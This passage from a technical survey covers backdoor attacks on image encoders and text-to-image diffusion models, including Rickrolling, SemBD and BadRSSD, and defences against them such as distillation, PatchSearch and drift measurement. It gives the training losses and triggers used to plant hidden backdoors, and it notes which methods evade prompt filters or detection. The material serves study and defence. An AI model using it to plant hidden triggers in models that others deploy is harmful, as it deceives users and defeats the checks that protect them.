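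Dai and colleagues also found that triggered pictures clump together even when the ASR is low. They propose using this as a watermark. A dataset's owner would plant a weak backdoor in it, then check a suspect model for the clump to find out whether someone trained it on the data without permission. A defender may likewise still be able to detect a backdoor when its ASR is low.

### Defences against newer poisons

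Detectors that look for such a clump work better on small images. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one such detector, DECREE, scored 0.96 against Noisy Alignment on CIFAR-10 but 0.31 on ImageNet-100, where guessing would again score 0.5. Its score against BadEncoder also fell, from 1.0 to 0.52, so at least part of the drop comes from the detector or the larger images rather than from Noisy Alignment.

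A defender who controls the training can filter the data. According to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), PatchSearch trains a model on the suspect data, uses it to find and remove poisoned images, and then trains again on the rest. Against Noisy Alignment with MoCo v2, it removed 38,710 images, but these included fewer than half of the poisoned ones, and the attack success rate was still 61%.

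Distillation is applied after the encoder has been trained. The defender trains a new encoder to reproduce the old one's similarities between pictures, using only clean pictures, so the trigger never appears in the new encoder's training data. In Saha's tests with 1% poison, distilling with a clean set a quarter the size of the training data reduced the number of patched pictures assigned to the target from 1,683 to 38. Accuracy dropped from 50.1% to 44.6%, and to 32.1% when the clean set was a twentieth the size of the training data. Chen and colleagues found that distillation also reduced Noisy Alignment's success rate to below 1%, again with a considerable loss of accuracy.

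Distillation removed the backdoor less completely in a setting that uses no labels at any stage. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, poisoned models that learn representations and sort pictures into groups at the same time. The contrastive loss ties a surviving trigger to a region of the representation space, and the part of the loss that keeps group assignments consistent strengthens this link, so pictures with the trigger end up in the wrong groups. Distillation restored much of the model's ability to sort pictures but did not fully remove the trigger's influence.

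Chen and colleagues propose a defence that restricts the cropping their attack exploits. It requires every crop to cover at least 80% of a picture, so no crop can fall entirely within one half of a composite, and the encoder never receives the patched panda and the target as separate views. This cut the ASR from 82.3% to 0.5%. But contrastive training depends on varied crops to learn what pictures have in common, and accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%. Without random cropping, accuracy was 36.1%.

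## Backdoors in the text representations of image generators

In a text-to-image generator, the denoiser uses the prompt's representation at every step. An attacker who changes this representation can put the trigger in the prompt without controlling the starting noise, which BadDiffusion requires.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion, the open generator used in most of this research, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its text encoder, taken from CLIP, computes one vector $c_i$ for each token. The vector also reflects the rest of the prompt, so "roses" has a different vector in "a pack of blue roses" than in "a pack of roses".

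These vectors enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. As Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain, each layer has two learned matrices that convert every token's vector into a key and a value:

$$k_i = W_K c_i, \qquad v_i = W_V c_i$$

Each position in the unfinished picture supplies a vector of its own, the query $q$. The layer compares the query with every key and outputs a weighted average of the values:

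$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $m$ is the length of a key. The keys determine which tokens influence a position, and the values determine what those tokens contribute.

Suppose a prompt has only the tokens "dog" and "beach", with values (1, 0) and (0, 1). At one position in the picture, the scaled comparison $q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m}$ gives 2 for "dog" and 0 for "beach". The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the layer outputs (0.88, 0.12), which pushes that part of the picture towards a dog. If someone alters the text encoder so that it gives "dog" the vector for "cat", the same calculation produces a cat, even though the denoiser is working correctly.

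Keys and values depend only on the prompt, so a change to them applies at every position and every noise step. Orgad and colleagues used this for a harmless purpose, editing the matrices that compute the keys and values so that a request for roses produces blue ones. These matrices hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters, and the edit took about 0.4 seconds. An attacker can tamper with the same matrices or with the text encoder that feeds them.

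### A look-alike letter in *Rickrolling the Artist*

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, were the first to backdoor a text-to-image system through its text encoder. The attacker does not change the part of the system that generates images. In the paper's main example, the trigger is a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter but has a different character code. When the Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin one in a prompt for a boat on a lake, the system produces an image of the singer Rick Astley instead.

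Training uses two copies of the clean encoder. The teacher $E$ stays fixed, and the student $\tilde{E}$ learns the backdoor by minimising a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w \in X'} d\big(E(w), \tilde{E}(w)\big)}_{\text{utility}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} d\big(E(y), \tilde{E}(v \oplus t)\big)}_{\text{backdoor}}$$

Here $d$ is the negative cosine similarity, $v \oplus t$ is a caption with the trigger inserted, and $y$ is the target prompt. The utility loss keeps the vectors of ordinary captions close to the teacher's, and the backdoor loss moves the vectors of triggered captions toward the teacher's vector for $y$. A second version of the attack uses the original caption plus an attribute, such as a black-and-white style, as the target, so the trigger changes only one aspect of the picture.

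Both losses compare representations, so this is a representation-level attack, closely related to BadEncoder. BadEncoder needs an extra loss to keep the representation of its reference image from changing, whereas Struppek and colleagues take the target vector from the frozen teacher, so it stays fixed. But this also means that no loss specifically keeps the student's own vector for the target prompt from changing.

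The table gives averages over five encoders, each with a different target prompt. The last row gives CLIP's accuracy in classifying images with class sentences.

| Measure | Clean encoder | Backdoored | Backdoored without the utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of triggered prompts to the target | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of ordinary prompts to their clean vectors | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
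| FID | 17.05 | 17.54 | 155.49 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet pictures | 69.8% | 69.2% | 2.2% |

The triggered pictures matched the target prompt about as well as pictures that a clean system generated from that prompt. Adding one backdoor took less than two minutes, and an encoder with 32 backdoors still worked. When Struppek and colleagues put that encoder into an image search engine without adapting the attack, the triggers retrieved pictures close to their targets. For some prompts, though, parts of the original request still appeared in the picture, and removing them required changing more than one letter.

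Newer generators combine several text encoders, which makes it harder for a backdoor to override the whole prompt. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied the same losses to Stable Diffusion 3, which has three text encoders. Backdooring one encoder was enough to replace a dog with another object in every test picture. To override the whole prompt, they had to alter all three encoders, which raised the success rate to 98%, from 70% with two.

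A filter that looks for foreign letters would catch the Cyrillic "o", but Struppek and colleagues also used emojis and ordinary words as triggers. Later detectors therefore examine what the prompt does inside the model. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply the cross-attention scores by a constant and record how much each layer's output changes. Doubling the scores in the dog-and-beach example raises the weight on "dog" from 0.88 to 0.98. Ordinary prompts usually produce small, smooth changes like this one, while prompts with a trigger produce larger, less regular changes, including in a model with the Rickrolling backdoor. The method's detection score was on average 9.1% higher than the best earlier detector's.

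### A region of meaning as the trigger

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SemBD, an attack triggered by a prompt's meaning rather than by a fixed string, such as a letter or an emoji, that a defender can search for. The trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and it works however the user words it. In one test, the trigger makes the generator draw an astronaut on a horse on Mars.

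SemBD leaves the text encoder alone and edits the key and value matrices. With $W$ for the clean matrices and $W'$ for the edited ones, the backdoor loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} = \sum_{i} \Big( \alpha_k \big\lVert W'_K c^{(i)}_{\text{trigger}} - W_K c_{\text{target}} \big\rVert^2 + \alpha_v \big\lVert W'_V c^{(i)}_{\text{trigger}} - W_V c_{\text{target}} \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

where $i$ runs over differently worded versions of the trigger sentence and the two constants $\alpha$ set the balance between keys and values. The loss is low when the edited model gives every version the keys and values that the clean model gives the target. A second loss, the regularisation, takes fragments of the trigger sentences, such as "the cat in the yard", and keeps their keys and values at the clean model's. Again, both losses compare internal vectors, and neither involves a finished picture.

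The attack works on new wordings because the encoder gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, and the matrix maps similar vectors to similar keys. If the vectors of two prompts differ by at most $\epsilon$, their keys differ by at most $\epsilon\lVert W'_K \rVert$, where $\lVert W'_K \rVert$ is the matrix's overall size. For a difference of 0.1 and a matrix of size 2, the keys are at most 0.2 apart. A paraphrase that the attacker never used in training therefore also ends up near the target. The same bound applies to prompts that resemble the trigger but mean something different, so the backdoor tends to spread to them too.

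Chen and colleagues trained on 11 wordings and tested on 100 new ones that GPT-5 wrote. All 100 activated the backdoor. Across five trigger-target pairs, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on its larger successor, SDXL.

They also measured how often incomplete versions of the trigger activated the backdoor. Without regularisation, the rate was 78% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. With it, the rates fell to 3.0% and 5.7%. These rates are for fragments of the kind that the regularisation suppresses. Full sentences with one element missing are a harder test, and the more realistic one, since people don't usually type fragments:

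| Change to the trigger | Example | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No action | "In the yard, this cat is with the butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No scene | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | "The cat is in the yard" | 0.0% | 2.0% |
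| Similar event | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | A jet flying among clouds | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A prompt's similarity to the trigger only roughly predicts how often it activates the backdoor. Chen and colleagues conclude that less similar prompts generally activate it less often, but on SDXL, prompts with no subject had an average similarity of 0.91 and activated it 38% of the time, while prompts with no action had a similarity of 0.93 and activated it 13% of the time. The region that activates the backdoor evidently has a more complicated shape than a ball around the trigger sentence.

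SemBD comes closer than the earlier attacks to hiding a trigger in the representation. The user still has to type a prompt, but no particular letter or word is the trigger, and only the model's representation determines which sentences activate the backdoor. The drawback for the attacker is that an innocent user can activate it by asking for a cat and a butterfly. Filters that inspect incoming prompts are much worse at detecting SemBD than most earlier attacks.

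Ordinary pictures also change somewhat. FID improved slightly, from 24.5 to 23.8, but the score for how well pictures match clean prompts fell from 26.4 to 25.3. LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical pictures, was 0.33 between the two models' pictures, compared with 0.18 for the Rickrolling attack in the same test. These figures alone don't show that the model has become less useful, since a different picture isn't necessarily worse.

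### A black-and-white cat in colour

In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) found clearer damage from the Rickrolling attack. They used it to plant a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder that adds a black-and-white style whenever the prompt contains the trigger, the character "6". They then requested the same style without the trigger, using the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat". The clean system produced a black-and-white picture, but the backdoored one produced a colour picture.

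To explain this, Chen and Zhu define the drift of a prompt $x$ as the difference between its vectors in the two encoders:

$$\Delta f(x) = f_{\text{backdoored}}(x) - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

They then compare the target prompt $x_0$ with a neighbour $x_0 + \delta$, a prompt with a slightly different meaning. For a small difference $\delta$, the neighbour's drift is approximately

$$\underbrace{\Delta f(x_0)}_{\text{drift of the target}} + \underbrace{J_\Delta\,\delta}_{\text{extra drift of the neighbour}}$$

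Each entry of the Jacobian $J_\Delta$ is the rate at which one number in the drift changes as the prompt moves in one direction. They argue that the first term is small because the utility loss keeps the target itself roughly in place. The backdoor loss, however, pulls many triggered prompts towards the target, and the encoder can only fit them there by stretching or squeezing the surrounding space. This makes the rates in the Jacobian large near the target, so the second term dominates.

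Suppose the space has two dimensions, the target does not move at all, and the Jacobian is

$$J_\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

A neighbour that differs from the target by (0.5, 0) drifts by (0.4, 0), which is 80% of its original distance from the target. One that differs by (0, 0.5) drifts by only (0, 0.025). The distortion is strong in one direction and weak in the other, a pattern Chen and Zhu call low-rank. If "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo" both differ from the target mainly in the first direction, the backdoor displaces them together, whatever subject the user asks for.

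Chen and Zhu tested both parts of this description. For many prompts, they calculated the difference in drift between the prompt and each neighbour, then divided it by the distance between the two in the clean encoder. In the example, that ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the first neighbour and 0.05 for the second. They also calculated how much of the variation in drift lies along its two main directions. Both measures were higher around black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones.

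These measurements support a local, directional distortion, but its explanation is less certain. The formula describes how a distortion would spread and does not prove that training must produce one. It also assumes that the target stays nearly still, while the prompt for a black-and-white cat explicitly includes the target style. A simpler explanation for that failure is that the attack has no loss for keeping the target prompt in place. The utility loss covers the target only when a black-and-white caption happens to appear among the ordinary ones.

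### What SEMAD measures

Chen and Zhu's framework, SEMAD, has one measure for the encoder and one for the pictures. The semantic drift score (SDS) is

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x), f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)$$

and is 0 when a prompt's vector still points the same way. For the pictures, they generate one image with each encoder from the same starting noise and use an untouched CLIP model to score how well each matches the prompt. The change in the score is

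$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, I_{\text{backdoored}}) - s(x, I_{\text{clean}})$$

so a negative value means that the backdoored system follows the prompt less well.

They combined 20 subjects, such as a cat or a bridge, with six phrases for the target style to make 120 prompts. Another 120 prompts used neutral phrases such as "studio photo" and served as controls. None contained the trigger. For a backdoor whose target was a dog, they varied the breed or the word for the dog instead.

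| Target of the backdoor | Average drift near the target, relative to controls | Change in how well pictures match prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times | significantly worse than controls ($t = -3.61$, $p < 0.001$) |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times | not reported |
| Dog | 1.50 times | no significant difference ($t = 0.21$, $p = 0.83$) |

The $t$ statistic compares the averages of two groups relative to their spread. For black-and-white prompts, the loss reached 0.10 in the worst cases, about a third of a typical score of 0.30, while controls stayed close to 0. The evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the $p$-value suggests, because prompts that share a subject or phrase are not independent.

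The difference between dog prompts and controls is too small to show that the dog backdoor damaged pictures, though Chen and Zhu argue that it still harmed the most vulnerable prompts. The worst 5% of dog prompts lost at least 0.026, compared with at least 0.023 for the worst 5% of controls, and the worst 1% of controls did slightly worse than the worst 1% of dog prompts. Chen and Zhu suggest that objects occupy compact regions of the representation space, whereas a style is a direction that prompts about many subjects share.

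The pattern extends to other attacks that retrain an encoder. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) poisons a generator's training pictures so that one concept produces another, and the damage "bled through" to related concepts. Chen and Zhu reproduced a version that turns dogs into cats, and found that it also made pictures match ordinary cat prompts less well. They also tested Noisy Alignment, the poisoning attack on image encoders, with a lorikeet as the target. Pictures of other birds drifted more than unrelated pictures, and slightly more than pictures of lorikeets.

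However, the damage to prompts without the trigger depends heavily on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Textual inversion trains only the input vector of one placeholder word and leaves the rest of the encoder frozen. With this method, black-and-white prompts and controls scored nearly the same, apart from a few outliers. The damage is therefore a side effect of retraining the encoder's weights, and an attacker can plant a backdoor while causing hardly any.

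### Normal on average

Struppek and colleagues wrote that their backdoored encoder showed no suspicious behaviour on clean prompts. Their measurements agree, but the similarity of 0.98 for ordinary prompts is an average over 10,000 captions, which can hide a large change in a few of them. The SDS is 1 minus the same similarity, so 0.98 corresponds to an average drift of 0.02. If one caption in 100 asks for a black-and-white picture and drifts 9.43 times as much as the others, or by about 0.19, the overall average rises only from 0.020 to 0.022, and the similarity still rounds to 0.98. FID can miss the damage in the same way, and it doesn't measure whether any picture follows its prompt.

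Averages alone therefore cannot show that a representation-level backdoor leaves normal behaviour intact. Retraining a text encoder to link a trigger with a style does change normal behaviour near the target. For object targets, Chen and Zhu found extra drift in the vectors but no reliable effect on the pictures. They did not test SemBD, but it has a related failure in that incomplete sentences can activate it. A user who asks for a cat chasing a butterfly, without mentioning a yard, sometimes gets the attacker's picture. Wang and colleagues also judge BadRSSD's clean performance by averages such as FID, so it would need a similar check near its target.

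Disabling the trigger may not repair this damage. One existing defence edits the model so that a detected trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. Chen and Zhu argue that this edit barely affects prompts without the trigger, so their vectors would stay distorted. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of a repaired model. They propose retraining the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts.

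### Drift as a detection signal

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could still look for drift by running thousands of ordinary prompts through a suspect encoder and a clean one, then checking for a concept whose neighbours have all moved. For the black-and-white backdoor, a ninefold difference would stand out. However, Chen and Zhu present SEMAD as a diagnostic tool and have not tested it as a detector, so it has no alarm threshold and its false alarm rate is unknown.

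The biggest practical obstacle to measuring drift is that it requires the clean encoder. If a publisher claims to offer an exact copy of OpenAI's CLIP encoder, the user can detect tampering by comparing the two files and can switch to the original. Measuring drift is more useful when the publisher openly offers a modified encoder and the user wants to know what else changed, but in that case an innocent modification can look much like an attack.

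People also retrain text encoders for legitimate purposes. *TEA* (2026) describes a method that alters only the text encoder to stop a generator from producing unwanted content, and Struppek and colleagues showed that their backdoor technique can suppress nudity. Removing a concept also affects neighbouring ones. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that removing "red car" from a generator also affects "red bus", and *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that removing koalas damages pictures of tree kangaroos. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes the problem to structure in the cross-attention values that the removed concept shares with others. Chen and Zhu similarly attribute drift to shared directions.

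Even the edit that turned roses blue had this effect. Orgad and colleagues tested their method on many such edits, using neighbouring prompts whose pictures should have stayed the same. The share of pictures that stayed the same fell from 90% to 68%, while FID improved from 12.67 to 12.10.

For comparison, Chen and Zhu harmlessly retrained an encoder on general captions and tested it on general prompts. Its pictures matched their prompts about as well as before the retraining. A fairer comparison would use an encoder deliberately edited for one concept and test it near that concept.

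The encoder half of SEMAD also can't detect attacks on other parts of the model that process the prompt. SemBD doesn't change the text encoder, so its drift score is exactly 0 for every prompt. A defender would have to compare keys and values instead, or generate images and check them, which takes much longer for thousands of prompts. Strong local drift is therefore a reason to investigate what a publisher did to a particular concept, but a lack of drift in the text encoder is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

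## What the training of a self-supervised diffusion model leaves free

In a text-to-image generator, the denoiser receives the text encoder's representation as input. It also forms its own representations, which other software can use to recognise pictures. Wang and colleagues argue that this exposes self-supervised diffusion models to a new kind of attack because their latent space is "unconstrained". Whether that is true depends on which space they mean and how training constrains it.

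### Features from removing noise

Recognizing that a noisy picture shows a dog helps a network remove the noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested how much ordinary diffusion models learn about pictures by learning to remove noise. They added a little noise to a picture, ran the denoiser once and recorded the numbers in one of its inner layers, averaged over all positions in the picture. They froze the denoiser and trained a single linear layer to predict the picture's class from these numbers. The share of test pictures that this layer labels correctly is the linear-probe accuracy, a standard measure of how useful features are.

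On CIFAR-10, a strong image generator reached 95.9% classification accuracy, compared with 94.0% for an encoder trained with SimCLR and 96.3% for a network trained on labels throughout. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, it reached only 50.0%, while the network trained on labels reached 69.3%. The best layer and noise level varied with the model and the dataset, so Xiang and colleagues searched for them using labelled pictures.

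Xiang and colleagues explain the features by comparing denoising with contrastive learning. The denoiser has to recover the same clean picture from many noisy versions of it, which resemble the altered copies that SimCLR makes. But the contrastive loss compares the vectors of two copies directly, while the denoising loss depends only on the output. Two noisy versions of a dog picture could have very different vectors in a middle layer, as long as the later layers turned both into the same clean picture. In practice, the layers with the most useful features gave similar vectors to noisy versions of one picture and spread the vectors of different pictures apart.

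### What l-DAE keeps and discards

In *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed a modern image generator step by step to find out which components its features depend on. The table shows their first changes, and each row includes the changes above it. The generator works on compressed images, and the perceptual and adversarial losses are used to train the network that compresses them.

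| Model | Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 57.5% | 11.6 |
| No class labels as input | 62.5% | 30.9 |
| No perceptual loss | 58.4% | 54.3 |
| No adversarial loss | 59.0% | 75.6 |
| More training on lightly noised pictures | 63.4% | 93.2 |

The features improved overall while the generated pictures became much worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that feature quality and picture quality are not correlated, whereas Xiang and colleagues report that better generators have better features. The results are compatible because Xiang and colleagues mostly compared ordinary generators that differed in size, training time or noise settings. One exception in their study was a model with 64 noise levels instead of 1,000, which could not generate meaningful pictures but lost less than three percentage points of accuracy. FID, which users may check before deploying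 a model, is therefore a poor guide to its features.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the compression network with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which image patches vary most. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours contains 768 numbers, which PCA reduces to coordinates along a few of these directions.

For example, in a patch of two pixels, the values tend to be similar, so the main direction is the one in which both rise together. For pixel values of 0.6 and 0.8, the coordinate in that direction is (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 = 0.99. The other coordinate, which measures the difference between the pixels, is 0.14. Converting only the first coordinate back to pixel values gives 0.7 for both. If noise adds 0.28 to that coordinate before the conversion, both pixels become 0.9.

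Keeping 16 or 32 coordinates per patch gave the best features, with an accuracy of about 65%, while adding noise to all 768 pixel values gave 23.6%. Three other compression methods followed the same pattern, so having few dimensions matters more than the method. This is probably because a network can remove much of the noise on separate pixels by averaging neighbouring ones, without recognising anything in the picture. Noise on the main coordinates changes a whole patch at once, so the network has to use the rest of the picture to correct it.

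The final model, the latent denoising autoencoder or l-DAE, converts each patch $x_0$ to coordinates, adds noise, and converts the result back to pixels:

$$z_0 = V x_0, \qquad z_t = z_0 + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon, \qquad x_t = V^{\top} z_t$$

The rows of the matrix $V$ are the main directions, and $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the noise. The network receives the noisy picture made of all the patches $x_t$ and predicts the original. To compute the loss, the training program expresses the error in each patch in all 768 PCA directions, as $r_1, \dots, r_{768}$:

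$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_t \sum_{i=1}^{768} w_i\, r_i^2$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the main directions and 0.1 for the rest, so an error of 0.3 gives a weighted squared error of 0.09 in a main direction and 0.009 in a minor one. The factor $\lambda_t$ gives less weight to very noisy pictures.

Training with a single noise level instead of many lowered accuracy only from 64.5% to 61.5%. Chen and colleagues infer that the features come mainly from denoising rather than from the gradual diffusion process. With longer training and a larger network, l-DAE reached 75.0%, just below the 75.8% of MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, reached 77.6%.

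### PCA coordinates and learned features

Both the PCA coordinates and the numbers inside the network can pass for a model's "latent representation", but an attacker can do very different things with them. Chen and colleagues compute $V$ once from a large random sample of patches, without training a network, and liken its use to image pre-processing. Because the transform is linear, adding a pattern $\delta$ to a patch has the same effect whatever the patch shows:

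$$V(x + \delta) = Vx + V\delta$$

In the two-pixel example, adding 0.2 to both pixels always raises the main coordinate by 0.28. Training the network cannot change this, so an attacker cannot use training to hide an association between a trigger and a target in the PCA coordinates. To give a triggered dog the coordinates of a truck, the attacker would have to change the picture or the program that computes the coordinates. This matters for BadRSSD because part of its objective compares PCA coordinates.

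A trigger in one corner also changes few of these coordinates. A 256 × 256 picture divided into 16 × 16 patches has 256 patches. A 16 × 16 trigger in the lower right corner fills exactly one, so the coordinates of the other 255 stay the same.

The features inside the network depend on weights that training can change. Attention layers combine information from all the patches, so a single altered patch can change the features of the whole picture. If a model's weights contain a backdoor, the association between the trigger and its effect has to be in this learned part.

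### Dispersion and the clean model RSSD

Wang and He (2025), in *Diffuse and Disperse*, add a term to a diffusion model's loss that acts on these learned features directly. For a batch of noisy pictures with features $z_i$ at a chosen layer, the dispersive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\!\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

where the average covers all pairs in the batch, including each picture paired with itself. With two pictures and $\tau = 1$, the loss is 0 if their features are identical. At a squared distance of 1, the four terms are 1, 1, 0.37 and 0.37, and the loss is log 0.68, or −0.38. The loss falls as the features move apart, which corresponds to the part of a contrastive loss that separates different pictures. The part that pulls copies of one picture together is missing, and Wang and He rely on the denoising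 loss to do that job.

The added term improved image generation on ImageNet in every model Wang and He tested. It lowered FID from 36.49 to 32.35 in a mid-sized model, from 2.06 to 1.97 in their largest model, and from 3.43 to 3.21 in a one-step generator. In the mid-sized model, adding the corresponding full contrastive loss instead either raised FID to 43.66 or left it almost unchanged, depending on how they added noise to the two copies. They did not test whether the features became better for recognising pictures, and left that to future work.

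The loss does not necessarily spread features more evenly, because it also falls if every vector gets longer. Doubling all the vectors in the example raises the squared distance to 4 and lowers the loss to −0.67 without changing their arrangement. Wang and He did find that the vectors became considerably longer. Xu and colleagues describe a later analysis that attributes the gains instead to greater variety between the features of different layers.

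Wang and colleagues combine l-DAE with the dispersive loss to make the clean model that they later attack, Regularized Self-Supervised Diffusion (RSSD). Its training objective is

$$L_{\text{RSSD}} = L_{\text{SSL}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{disp}}$$

where $L_{\text{SSL}}$ is l-DAE's weighted error. RSSD divides pictures into patches of 768 numbers and keeps 48 main components of each. Wang and colleagues also list a smaller patch size, 4 × 4 pixels. Such a patch contains only 48 numbers in three colours, so keeping 48 components would not compress it at all.

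RSSD also differs from l-DAE by using a variational autoencoder (VAE), a separately trained compression network. After RSSD converts the noisy coordinates back to a picture, the VAE compresses the picture before the denoiser receives it. Wang and colleagues present this step as part of l-DAE's basic framework, but l-DAE's developers had removed their VAE, partly because PCA gave better features. RSSD therefore has a third space, the VAE's compressed pictures, between the PCA coordinates and the denoiser's features.

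Other parts of the clean model are hard to determine. In the main text, the noise strength $\sigma_t$ rises to √2, but its square and the square of the picture's weight must add up to 1. This is impossible because the square of √2 is 2. The supplement gives a maximum of 0.1. At that strength, the noisiest training input would be 0.995 times the picture plus 0.1 times the noise, which would hardly prepare a model to generate pictures from pure noise. The supplement also gives layer 3 as the source of the features for the dispersive loss in one place and layer 12 of a closely related network in another.

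Wang and colleagues justify the combination by saying that l-DAE's features are not uniform enough, but they do not compare RSSD with plain l-DAE. Chen and colleagues tuned l-DAE for recognition at the expense of generation, and Wang and He showed that dispersion helps generation. Neither result shows that a model combining l-DAE with dispersion would be good at both recognition and generation.

### Is the latent space unconstrained?

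Wang and colleagues call RSSD's latent space "unconstrained" in their abstract but attribute the risk to "highly structured" semantic spaces in their introduction. "Unconstrained" is wrong for the PCA coordinates, since a picture's pixels determine them. The learned features have some freedom. The denoising loss requires them to contain enough information to rebuild clean pictures, and the dispersive loss requires different pictures to have different features. But the dispersive loss depends only on distances, so its value stays the same if training rotates the feature space or swaps the features of a dog picture and a truck picture.

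A backdoor needs a more specific freedom, which is to treat triggered pictures differently without affecting clean ones. Suppose that three numbers describe each picture, and that the third is 0 for every clean picture and 1 when the trigger is present. Here are two encoders:

$$f(x) = (x_1,\; x_2), \qquad f'(x) = (x_1 - 0.8\,x_3,\;\; x_2 + 0.8\,x_3)$$

Both encoders give a clean dog, (0.9, 0.1, 0), the features (0.9, 0.1). They agree on every other clean picture too, so any loss that depends only on the features of clean pictures has the same value for both, and no test on clean pictures can distinguish them. For the dog with the trigger, (0.9, 0.1, 1), the first encoder still gives (0.9, 0.1), but the second gives (0.1, 0.9), where the features of trucks lie.

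For a denoiser, the equality is only approximate, because random noise will occasionally resemble a trigger. PCA also restricts which triggers can work. l-DAE and RSSD keep only a patch's main PCA coordinates, so a trigger that lies entirely in the other directions never reaches the network. Wang and colleagues describe their trigger as random noise. If its pixels are independent, only 48/768, or one sixteenth, of its squared size survives on average. The plain grey box they use in their demonstrations would survive almost intact.

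The same freedom exists without any representation. A classifier that outputs "dog" when $x_1 - x_2$ is positive agrees on all clean pictures with one that uses $x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3$ instead. For the triggered dog, the first computes 0.8 and outputs "dog", while the second computes −1.2 and outputs "truck".

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a general version of this for binary classifiers. If clean data occupy only some of the available dimensions, an attacker can put the trigger in an unused one. With enough poisoned examples, ordinary training then produces a classifier that is accurate on clean data and wrong on triggered data. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the clean dataset, so they can be a tiny share of the training data. When the data use only a small fraction of the dimensions, even a random direction will usually work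 as a trigger.

They trace the vulnerability to memorization capacity, their term for the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a model could give arbitrary labels while still labelling the real data correctly. Some learning problems leave no room for a successful backdoor. In others, restricting the model can expose the attack. For example, if the trigger is small compared with the gap between the classes and the defender limits the size of a linear classifier's weights, no permitted classifier can fit a heavily poisoned training set perfectly, which is a sign of poisoning. In this theory, a backdoor is possible because the model has spare capacity outside the clean data, whether the attacker uses it to change a label or a feature vector.

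BadDiffusion exploits the same gap in an image generator, since training on clean noise does not determine what the model does with shifted noise. Training constrains the model's output on clean noise much more. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10 and found that they turned the same starting noise into similar pictures, despite different training methods. The least similar pair scored 0.7 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1.

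### What is different about a feature vector

An output can be wrong, as when a dog is labelled "truck", but a feature vector such as (0.1, 0.9) has no correct value until something else interprets it. For example, a classifier that multiplies the features (0.9, 0.1) by the weights (2, 0) gives "dog" a score of 1.8. Doubling the first feature to 1.8 and halving its weight to 1 gives the same score.

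*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies how far this freedom extends in classifiers, language models and some contrastive methods, though not in diffusion models. If two models of the kinds it covers give exactly the same probabilities for every input and use all their feature dimensions, an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch, converts one model's features into the other's. If the probabilities are only nearly the same, the features need not be related by such a map.

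Their proof relies on very confident models. When a model gives almost all the probability to the correct class, the positions of the other classes hardly affect its output. Two models can give almost identical results even if one places cats between dogs and trucks and the other places trucks between dogs and cats. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks trained on CIFAR-10, some of which performed about equally well but had quite different features. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar features, so large models may have less of this freedom. According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), independently trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities, even when they learn from the same data.

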